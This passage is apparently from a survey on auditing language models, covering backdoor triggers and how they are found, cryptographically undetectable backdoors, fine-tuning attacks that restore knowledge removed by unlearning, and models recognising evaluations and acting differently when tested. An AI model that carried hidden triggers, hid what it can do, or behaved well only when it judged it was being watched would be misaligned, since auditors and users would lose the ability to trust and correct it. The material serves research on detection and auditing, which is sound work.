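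With planted behaviors, unlike natural ones, the auditor's tools often come from a copy of the same model without the behavior, which could also make white-box tools look more effective than they are. When Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter before planting a behavior, the model described the behavior in 22% to 26% of its answers. When they trained the adapter on a model that already had the behavior, the rate fell to between 8% and 10%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether the benefits of white-box tools carry over to behaviors that nobody planted.

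## Finding secret trigger phrases

Many of the behaviors planted for audits appear in ordinary conversation or, as in AuditBench, once the conversation reaches the right subject. But a model can also behave well until a prompt contains one particular phrase. Researchers call the phrase a trigger, and the hidden response to it a backdoor or trojan. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding training examples that pair the phrase with the unwanted behavior. Internal access should matter most here, because a tester who can only type prompts may never type the trigger.

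### Why guessing fails

Suppose the trigger is five random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. The number of possibilities is

$$32{,}000^5\approx3.4\times10^{22}$$

Trying every possible trigger phrase would take about a billion years at a million guesses per second. A tester who made a billion different guesses would have about three chances in 100 trillion of finding the trigger.

The number of possible triggers is only part of the difficulty. GCG searches an even larger space when it looks for a 20-token suffix, but many suffixes work, and a partly successful one makes the wanted reply more likely, so the search can improve on it. With a secret trigger, if the model treats four correct tokens out of five like any other text, a failed guess rules out only that phrase. Gradients may not help either, because the score doesn't change until the whole trigger is present.

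Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, show that the number of queries needed to find a trigger depends heavily on what a failed guess reveals. They consider $H$ possible image classifiers, each with a different trigger. If the tester learns only whether a guess worked, finding the trigger takes $H-1$ queries in the worst case. If the classifier also returns one of several wrong labels, and these labels divide the remaining possibilities well, $\log_2(2H/3)$ queries are enough. By that formula, $3.4\times10^{22}$ possibilities would need about 75 queries. In another family of classifiers, the labels are equally varied but less informative, and the tester needs $H/3-1$ queries.

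Triggers that are topics or situations are much easier to guess. A language-model attacker can list several hundred subjects, write prompts about each and follow up on any odd answer. It doesn't need the exact words if the target model responds to meaning. Text-only testing therefore has a reasonable chance of finding a trigger such as "the user asks about AI regulation" and almost no chance of finding a random string.

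### Two early competitions

Two competitions, now of mainly historical interest, tested whether people with access to a model's weights could recover its triggers. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the organizers planted 1,000 triggers in a Pythia language model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received the model, all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of the strings, and had to find the triggers for the other 80 (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*).

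The organizers scored both how well the submitted triggers produced the target strings and how closely they resembled the planted ones. For target $i$, the resemblance score was

$$R_i=\frac{\sum_{t\in T_i}\;\max\{\mathrm{BLEU}(s,t):s\in S_i\}}{|T_i|}$$

where $T_i$ contains the planted triggers, $S_i$ contains the submitted ones, and BLEU measures how many words and word sequences two texts share. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives one entrant's scores alongside the baselines, on scales from 0 to 1.

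| Method | Resemblance to the planted triggers | Success at producing the targets |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, best run | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14 | – |

GCG almost always found a string that produced the target, but its strings resembled the planted triggers hardly more than random sentences did. Maloyan and colleagues report that the best entries in the competition scored about 0.16 for resemblance. Many different inputs can produce the same output, and nothing in the gradient search favored the planted one. GCG can also make ordinary models write chosen strings, so an auditor who finds an input that works hasn't shown that anybody planted a backdoor.

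Entrants in the other competition had to find triggers that worked on any request. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) trained five copies of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests unless a secret suffix followed them, with a different suffix for each copy. Entrants received the weights of all five models, a set of requests and a reward model that scored how safe an answer was. They submitted one suffix of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The final score was the sum of the five models' average rewards, so a lower score meant more harmful answers.

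| Entry | Internal information used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The planted triggers | – | −37.7 |
| TML | Differences between the models' embeddings, gradients | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | Differences between the models' embeddings | −29.7 |
| Cod | Gradients, within a genetic algorithm | −20.4 |
| No trigger | – | 12.0 |

An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token. The two leading entrants assumed that training on a trigger would change its tokens' embeddings more than usual. TML compared each model with the other four and kept only the tokens whose embeddings differed strongly in every comparison. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates, there are about 920 million possible five-token suffixes instead of $3.4\times10^{22}$, few enough for random search guided by the reward model.

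Mitka recovered one trigger exactly and a second except for its final exclamation mark. For the second, only four tokens stood out, but they were pieces of a readable English phrase, and Mitka guessed the rest. The organizers had hinted that some triggers were readable.

For two models, TML used gradients to choose tokens that made a common refusal less likely. On one of them, this again missed the planted trigger but found a suffix that shared no tokens with it and produced more harmful answers than the trigger did. Comparing embeddings, however, helped find the real triggers.

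That comparison needed several models trained from the same original, each with a different trigger, a setup Rando and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They also poisoned 25% of the training data, although earlier work had found 5% to be enough, and the higher proportion may have made the changed embeddings easier to spot.

Later methods can recover short triggers more reliably. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports that a method called CSO recovered a three-token English phrase in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and data, while a competing method recovered it in 7 to 19. Both methods recovered a one-token trigger every time.

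### Getting the model to leak its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for triggers without searching through all possible strings. Language models memorize some of their training data, and the researchers found that poisoned models often reproduce the examples used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger. Only one of the scanner's four steps needs access to the model's internals.

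| Step | What the scanner does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | Gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs with varied sampling settings | Control of the raw input, and the output text |
| Find patterns | Looks for strings that recur in the outputs | None beyond the collected text |
| Reconstruct | Scores pieces of those strings as possible triggers | Attention weights and token probabilities |
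| Classify | Compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidates | Text |

The leak step is grey-box, like text completion in AuditBench. None of the steps needs gradients.

To reconstruct the trigger, the scanner places each candidate $x$ before several ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and calculates

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

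where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights and a low total suggests a trigger. The attention term measures how much the model uses the candidate when processing the prompt. This is low for a real trigger, whose tokens interact mainly with one another. The entropy term is low when the model becomes unusually certain of what to write. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

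Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated a hateful sentence when the prompt contained the trigger, and on six that wrote insecure code. It found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 and five of the six, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The researchers also compared it with ICLScan, a method designed for black-box models, on 36 models. The scanner detected 31 of them and ICLScan detected 13, even though the researchers gave ICLScan the exact hidden output.

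This comparison favors the scanner, but it doesn't show how much the internal scores contributed. The leak step alone narrows the search from every possible string to those in a few hundred outputs. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and task. A tester without attention weights could try the recurring strings one by one and compare the answers, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how well this would work.

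The internal scores also caused some of the failures. In three of the five missed models from the larger group, the scanner ranked pieces of the hateful sentence above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings. The final step checks only for repetitive answers or insecure code, so other kinds of misbehavior would need their own checks.

### When near misses give a signal

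The counting example assumed that an almost correct trigger does nothing, but real backdoors often respond to inexact triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens. On a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. The larger Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. If one token is enough, a tester can feasibly search the whole vocabulary for it, even with text-only access. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted triggers could set off several kinds of backdoor.

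Attackers can make triggers more exact by training the model to ignore near misses. Near misses then reveal no sign of the backdoor in the model's text, but they may still reveal one in its activations. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). They trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentioned the books. They then fine-tuned a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. Since those prompts didn't include the trigger, the clean model learned the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor.

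The researchers compared the two models' activations on 518 groups of ten prompts. The differences for the groups about Harry Potter and about obsession with other fictional franchises were 6.1 and 2.7 standard deviations above the average. Neither kind of prompt was supposed to set off the backdoor, so a tester reading the answers would probably have seen nothing unusual. An auditor with access to the activations could have used the two groups to guess the trigger. But the test was somewhat easier than a real audit, because the researchers had included a few groups close to the triggers.

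The method is much less useful for random strings, which have no related topics. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on two models from the 2024 competition and detected differences in how they handled harmful requests, but an auditor couldn't work out the suffix from those differences. Microsoft's leak step has the opposite weakness. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested it on one of their own models, they found only weak evidence of memorized training examples. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect would need both methods.

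Recognizing a trigger is easier than finding one. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features from sparse autoencoders distinguished prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. A developer could use such features to monitor incoming messages, but an auditor would need a triggering input to identify the right features this way.

### What cryptography rules out

No practical search can find some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, using digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. A dishonest developer can add such a check to any classifier. The classifier then gives whatever output the developer chose when one part of the input is a valid signature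 for the rest, and behaves normally otherwise.

A tester who can only send queries cannot distinguish this classifier from the original with any feasible amount of computation. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. Under the same assumption, even a tester with the weights cannot find an input that sets off the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature. The weights may still reveal that a backdoor exists, since the construction doesn't hide the signature check. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

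They also proved a stronger result for a narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random. The dishonest developer uses the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. No feasible test can then reveal whether the network has a backdoor, even if the tester has the weights and the training data. The proof for one type of network assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for another type assumes that it is hard to find a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph, which is known as the planted clique problem.

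Language models have many layers, and training changes all their weights, so this stronger proof doesn't cover them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided that the developer then obfuscates them, rewriting the program to hide how it works while preserving what it does. It also outlines a version for language models. Developers don't normally obfuscate weights in this cryptographic sense before releasing them, so the paper's proof doesn't apply to a tester who has ordinary weights.

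The signature idea carries over to language models more directly. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A tester cannot set off these backdoors even with full access to the weights. But Draguns and colleagues acknowledge that such a tester might still detect them. An auditor with access to the weights could therefore have grounds to reject a model without learning the trigger.

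These proofs don't contradict Microsoft's results. All the backdoors in its tests came from training on poisoned examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues expected that planting backdoors this way would probably leave detectable traces. The scanner would probably miss a backdoor that somebody wrote directly into the weights, because the model would have no poisoned examples to leak.

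## Testing a model by changing it, and the case for giving auditors the weights

An auditor who has a model's weights can test for a hidden behavior without finding the input that triggers it. The auditor can fine-tune the model or alter its activations and see whether the behavior appears. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 for giving outside auditors the weights, and such tests are an important part of their case.

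### The evidence behind the case for more access

Casper and colleagues based their paper on some 350 earlier works and ran no experiments of their own. Those works support some of the paper's claims better than others.

| Claim | Support in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Attacks that use gradients are stronger | Measured on image models and on agents trained by reinforcement learning; for language models, mainly the success of GCG's transferred suffixes |
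| Resistance to attacks on activations indicates resistance to attacks on inputs | Measured on image models, extended to language models by reasoning |
| Fine-tuning exposes abilities that safety training only hid | Measured on language models, where a few harmful examples undid most of the safety training |
| A language model's explanations of its decisions are unreliable | Measured |
| Internal tools can show that a model lacks a certain flaw | Reasoning from an example |
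| Developers can train a model to pass known tests without fixing the flaw | Reasoning |
| Auditors need to test filters separately from the model | Reasoning |
| Training data and documents lead auditors to problems | Individual cases, such as audits that found child-abuse material in widely used datasets |
| Developers can give deep access without serious leaks | Comparison with other industries |

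Of the claims about white-box tests, the one about fine-tuning had the best evidence from language models themselves.

The claim that internal tools can rule out a flaw rests on an example about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If no classifier could predict from a model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The reasoning is sound, but a capable model almost certainly represents what a user has just told it, whether or not it panders. Few models would therefore pass this test, and a model might also pass because the classifier was too simple to detect the information.

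To guard against leaks, Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work at nuclear sites. The interface would need careful design, because some calculations on the weights would let an auditor reconstruct them. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

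### Black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that the ability to query the finished model is the one form of access an auditor cannot do without. Querying tests the model that customers will use. Flaws in the training data don't prove that this model is flawed, because the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness.

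Queries also have practical advantages. They reveal little about trade secrets, whereas an auditor with enough access could nearly rebuild the system. An auditor can invent situations that have not yet arisen and test the model on them before release. The same audit works on different models, even after a developer changes the architecture. Cen and Alur add that this kind of audit works better on software than on people. A hiring manager who knows an auditor is watching can misreport whom they would hire, but Cen and Alur consider a program's answers to an auditor a reliable guide to what it does in practice.

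They concede that outputs can't reveal a developer's intentions, which matter in much of US law. One of their examples is Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The change spread emotional content, and the company didn't detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen the training objective might have questioned the weighting much earlier.

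Cen and Alur accept that some audits also need token probabilities or other information, and Casper and colleagues never suggest that auditors should stop querying models. They differ mainly over routine audits, for which Cen and Alur want one procedure that works on every system and consider full access often unnecessary. Their main case study is a New York law on bias in hiring software, where the auditor knows in advance which statistics to calculate. A routine test is harder to specify for a dangerous ability that a model was trained to hide.

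### Fine-tuning and other tampering attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, supplied some of the measurements that the earlier argument lacked. They compared attacks that change the prompt with attacks that change the model, using 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to forget hazardous biology, a process called unlearning. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods, saved eight versions at different stages of each, and added one model that another group had released.

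Five of the attacks used only the prompt: GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, a version of PAIR and a handwritten prompt. The other six tampered with the model:

- Two added an optimized disturbance to its activations, one where the tokens enter the network and one at the fifth layer.
- One pruned the model, deleting the 15% of weights that seemed least important.
- One fine-tuned it on harmless Wikipedia text.
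- Two fine-tuned it on biology papers, either changing all the weights or training a small add-on known as a LoRA.

Success was measured by accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where random guessing scores about 25%. The table gives results for five of the unlearning methods, using the version of each that best combined forgetting with keeping general ability.

| Unlearning method | What the training does | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
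|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | Disturbs activations on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | Makes those activations resemble noise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | Imitates a model that lacks the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | Sends those activations in unrelated directions | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | Practices against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% |

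An auditor with only the prompt attacks would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge, but tampering restored almost all of it. TAR resisted tampering, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluently.

Fine-tuning on papers about hazardous biology might have taught the models the answers again, in which case the test would be little evidence of what they had kept. One run makes this unlikely as a general explanation. It used 64 texts about non-hazardous biology and updated the weights only once, yet accuracy rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A single update on other material could hardly have taught the models these facts, so they must have kept them.

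Fine-tuning also took little compute. Che and colleagues count between one and 16 passes through the model in each direction, compared with at least 5,120 forward passes for GCG. Their listed settings include some longer runs, of up to 50 updates, but these are still tiny by comparison.

Anyone who downloads a model can attack it by fine-tuning it, so testers have an obvious reason to try the same attack. Che and colleagues note that Meta reportedly didn't do so before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected such attacks and the defenses against them in a shared toolkit. The paper's motivation is that the best open models are only several months behind closed ones.

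### From a changed model to an unseen prompt

Most users of a closed model can't change its weights, so the case for testing it by tampering with them is less direct. A successful prompt attack gives a lower limit on how badly a model can behave, because a better prompt may exist, but an auditor would like an upper limit. Engineers get one for a building by loading it more heavily than its users ever will, and Che and colleagues propose testing models in the same way, by tampering with their weights.

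For attacks where the tokens enter the network, which alter their embeddings, the logic is close to a proof. With $d$ numbers per embedding, a prompt of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$ is one point in a continuous space, and if $s$ measures how fully the model misbehaves and $E(x)$ is the point for prompt $x$, then

$$\max_{z\in\mathbb{R}^{n\times d}} s(z)\;\ge\;\max_{x\in V^{n}} s\big(E(x)\big)$$

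If nothing in the whole space causes a failure, no prompt of that length can. This guarantee requires a perfect search, which nobody has. It also fails if the auditor limits the size of the disturbance so tightly that some prompts are excluded, as the limits Che and colleagues used might.

No such inequality holds for fine-tuning, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. The argument for fine-tuning rests on plausibility. If one small update restores an ability, the ability was still stored in the model and safety training had only blocked access to it. A prompt also changes the model's activations, so some prompt might get around the same block.

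But fine-tuning could also produce failures that no prompt can cause. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, for example, fine-tuning raised an honest model's score, which made the model look suspicious. Che and colleagues acknowledge that prompt attacks and tampering may work through different mechanisms.

Their data give fairly good empirical support for the upper limit. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a private prompt attack, which most of the research team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

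The prompt attacks were weak, however. GCG ran for 10 to 50 rounds, compared with 500 originally. Che and colleagues' version of PAIR used a small attacking model and had to find one suffix for all the questions instead of a prompt for each. They required a single suffix because one fitted to a particular question might simply force the right letter out of the model. But stronger attacks might have exceeded the limit more often, and the institute's attack exceeded it on five models instead of one.

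The limit is also loose. Excluding TAR, the best version from each method ended between 57% and 71% after tampering, and between 27% and 39% after the best prompt attack. When nearly every model fails a test badly, the results can't show which ones are safer when users can only send prompts. Prompt attacks worked better against RMU than against representation rerouting, while tampering worked less well, so ranking the two by tampering would have given the wrong order for prompts. Withstanding fine-tuning would be strong evidence that a model is safe, but no model in the study did so while remaining useful.

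An auditor may learn more about a closed model from gentler tampering. Pruning, fine-tuning on Wikipedia and the two attacks on activations did not set an upper limit, but their success rose and fell with that of the prompt attacks. Che and colleagues tried to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 with four prompt attacks as predictors, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, therefore rose from about 59% to 69%, a modest gain from internal access. The gain probably arises because prompt attacks mostly succeed on the same models, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, so a fifth prompt attack adds little to four.

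The predictions carried over poorly to a different subject test. When the institute measured dangerous biological ability with its own questions, only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted much. Results on refusals were similar but based on less evidence. Across nine versions of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning usually worked better than jailbreak prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether the results of one reliably predict the results of the other. All the models in both experiments came from Llama 3 8B, and nobody knows how well the pattern holds for models many times larger.

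### Models that recognize a test

Cen and Alur's comparison with hiring managers assumes that software doesn't act differently for an auditor, but language models may. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and may behave as usual even if it does believe it. But when a model considers the possibility, an auditor can't tell from its good answers whether it would also give them to a customer.

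A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so reading its output may not show whether it has done so. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B that could separate test prompts from prompts in real use. The probes also correctly labeled existing safety tests as tests, which suggests these tests look artificial to the model.

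With activation steering, an auditor can try to remove the recognition and repeat the test. The auditor first runs the model on test prompts and on ordinary conversations and finds a direction in which the two sets of activations differ. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to six open models, scales this direction to the typical size of the activations at the chosen layer. The steered activation is then

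$$a'_\ell=a_\ell+\alpha\,c_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the normal activation at layer $\ell$, $c_\ell$ is the scaled direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ should make the model treat the situation more as a test, and a negative one less. If a model misbehaves in 1% of cases normally and in 10% with a negative $\alpha$, its good behavior probably depended partly on recognizing the test. If the rate stays at 1%, either the recognition made no difference or the steering failed to remove it.

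*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether steering can affect a model's recognition of a test when the model never mentions it. Researchers trained a model to write a special marker when it recognized a test, without saying so in words. On most sets of prompts, telling the model that it was being evaluated made the marker much more common, while open remarks about testing stayed about as frequent as before. Steering the activations could both raise and lower the marker's frequency. This is encouraging, but the marker correlated only weakly (rank correlation 0.26) with the suspicions that the original model stated openly, and recognition that a model has been trained to signal may be easier to steer than recognition that arises naturally.

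A model may behave either better or worse when it recognizes a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* steers open reasoning models toward and away from this recognition and tracks their performance on safety tasks. It points out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if nothing real seems to be at stake. Removing the recognition could then make the model look safer than it did in the original test.

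A result can also change because the intervention damaged the model. Adding a large vector to the activations may disrupt a model's safety training, or its ability to follow the task, without affecting test recognition. Steering toward honesty in AuditBench, for instance, made models report faults they didn't have. An auditor can partly check for this by adding random vectors of the same size. If the random vectors change the behavior as much, the original result isn't evidence about test recognition.

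Changing the prompt alone can solve part of the problem. In a survey of open models, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that whether models recognized they were being tested depended much more on the plausibility of the task than on the realism of the surrounding scenario. Removing system-prompt instructions that asked the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated this recognition, even in capable models. However, most of the models rarely mentioned being tested to begin with, so they differ from the model that AISI tested.

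### What outside testers get in 2026

Outside testers can't run these steering experiments on most leading models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information from January 2026 and found no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model. Companies usually let testers send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning.

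A few testers have had more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with the classifiers' scores and descriptions of known weaknesses. OpenAI also told METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings, though METR could not verify this.

Testers are often short of time as well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week each for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A week is enough to run existing prompts but hardly enough to adapt fine-tuning or steering to an unfamiliar model, so giving testers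 the weights without more time might achieve little.

The European code asks for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, written reasoning, a version without refusal training, filters that testers can switch off | System prompt, topics covered in training, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
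| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and classifier scores | Also methods of internal tests and details of the tools the model can use | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and fine-tuning with any objective | Also details of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or when release depends on the result |

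Even AL1 gives a tester much more than a customer has, since no customer can switch off the filters or use a model without refusal training. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies today, because an interface can provide fine-tuning and token probabilities while keeping the weights hidden. AL2 would be enough for the most successful attacks in the study by Che and colleagues, but steering would need AL3. The evidence cited for AL3, including the unlearning and sandbagging studies, comes from open models, so a first trial on a closed model would also test whether the extra access is worth its risks.

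Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published the same month, grade audits by how much confidence they deserve. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, internal use of models and safety decisions, with access to model internals, records and staff in proportion to the audit's purpose. They recommend their lowest level, AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, for all leading developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, according to Brundage and colleagues. They also want findings to expire when the conditions behind them change, because a system can change within days of an audit.

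Stephen Casper is an author of both proposals and of the tampering study, so the three are not independent voices for deeper access.

Apollo Research, which tests models for covert pursuit of their own goals, wants evaluators to work inside the developer. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support: that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to do so during internal use, and that the company would detect reasoning about doing so. Even an auditor with the weights would struggle to check the claims about training and internal use, because checking them requires the company's records. Apollo has announced a first pilot toward this arrangement with OpenAI (monika_j and Hobbhahn, *Towards embedded evaluations for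 AI monitoring*, 2026).
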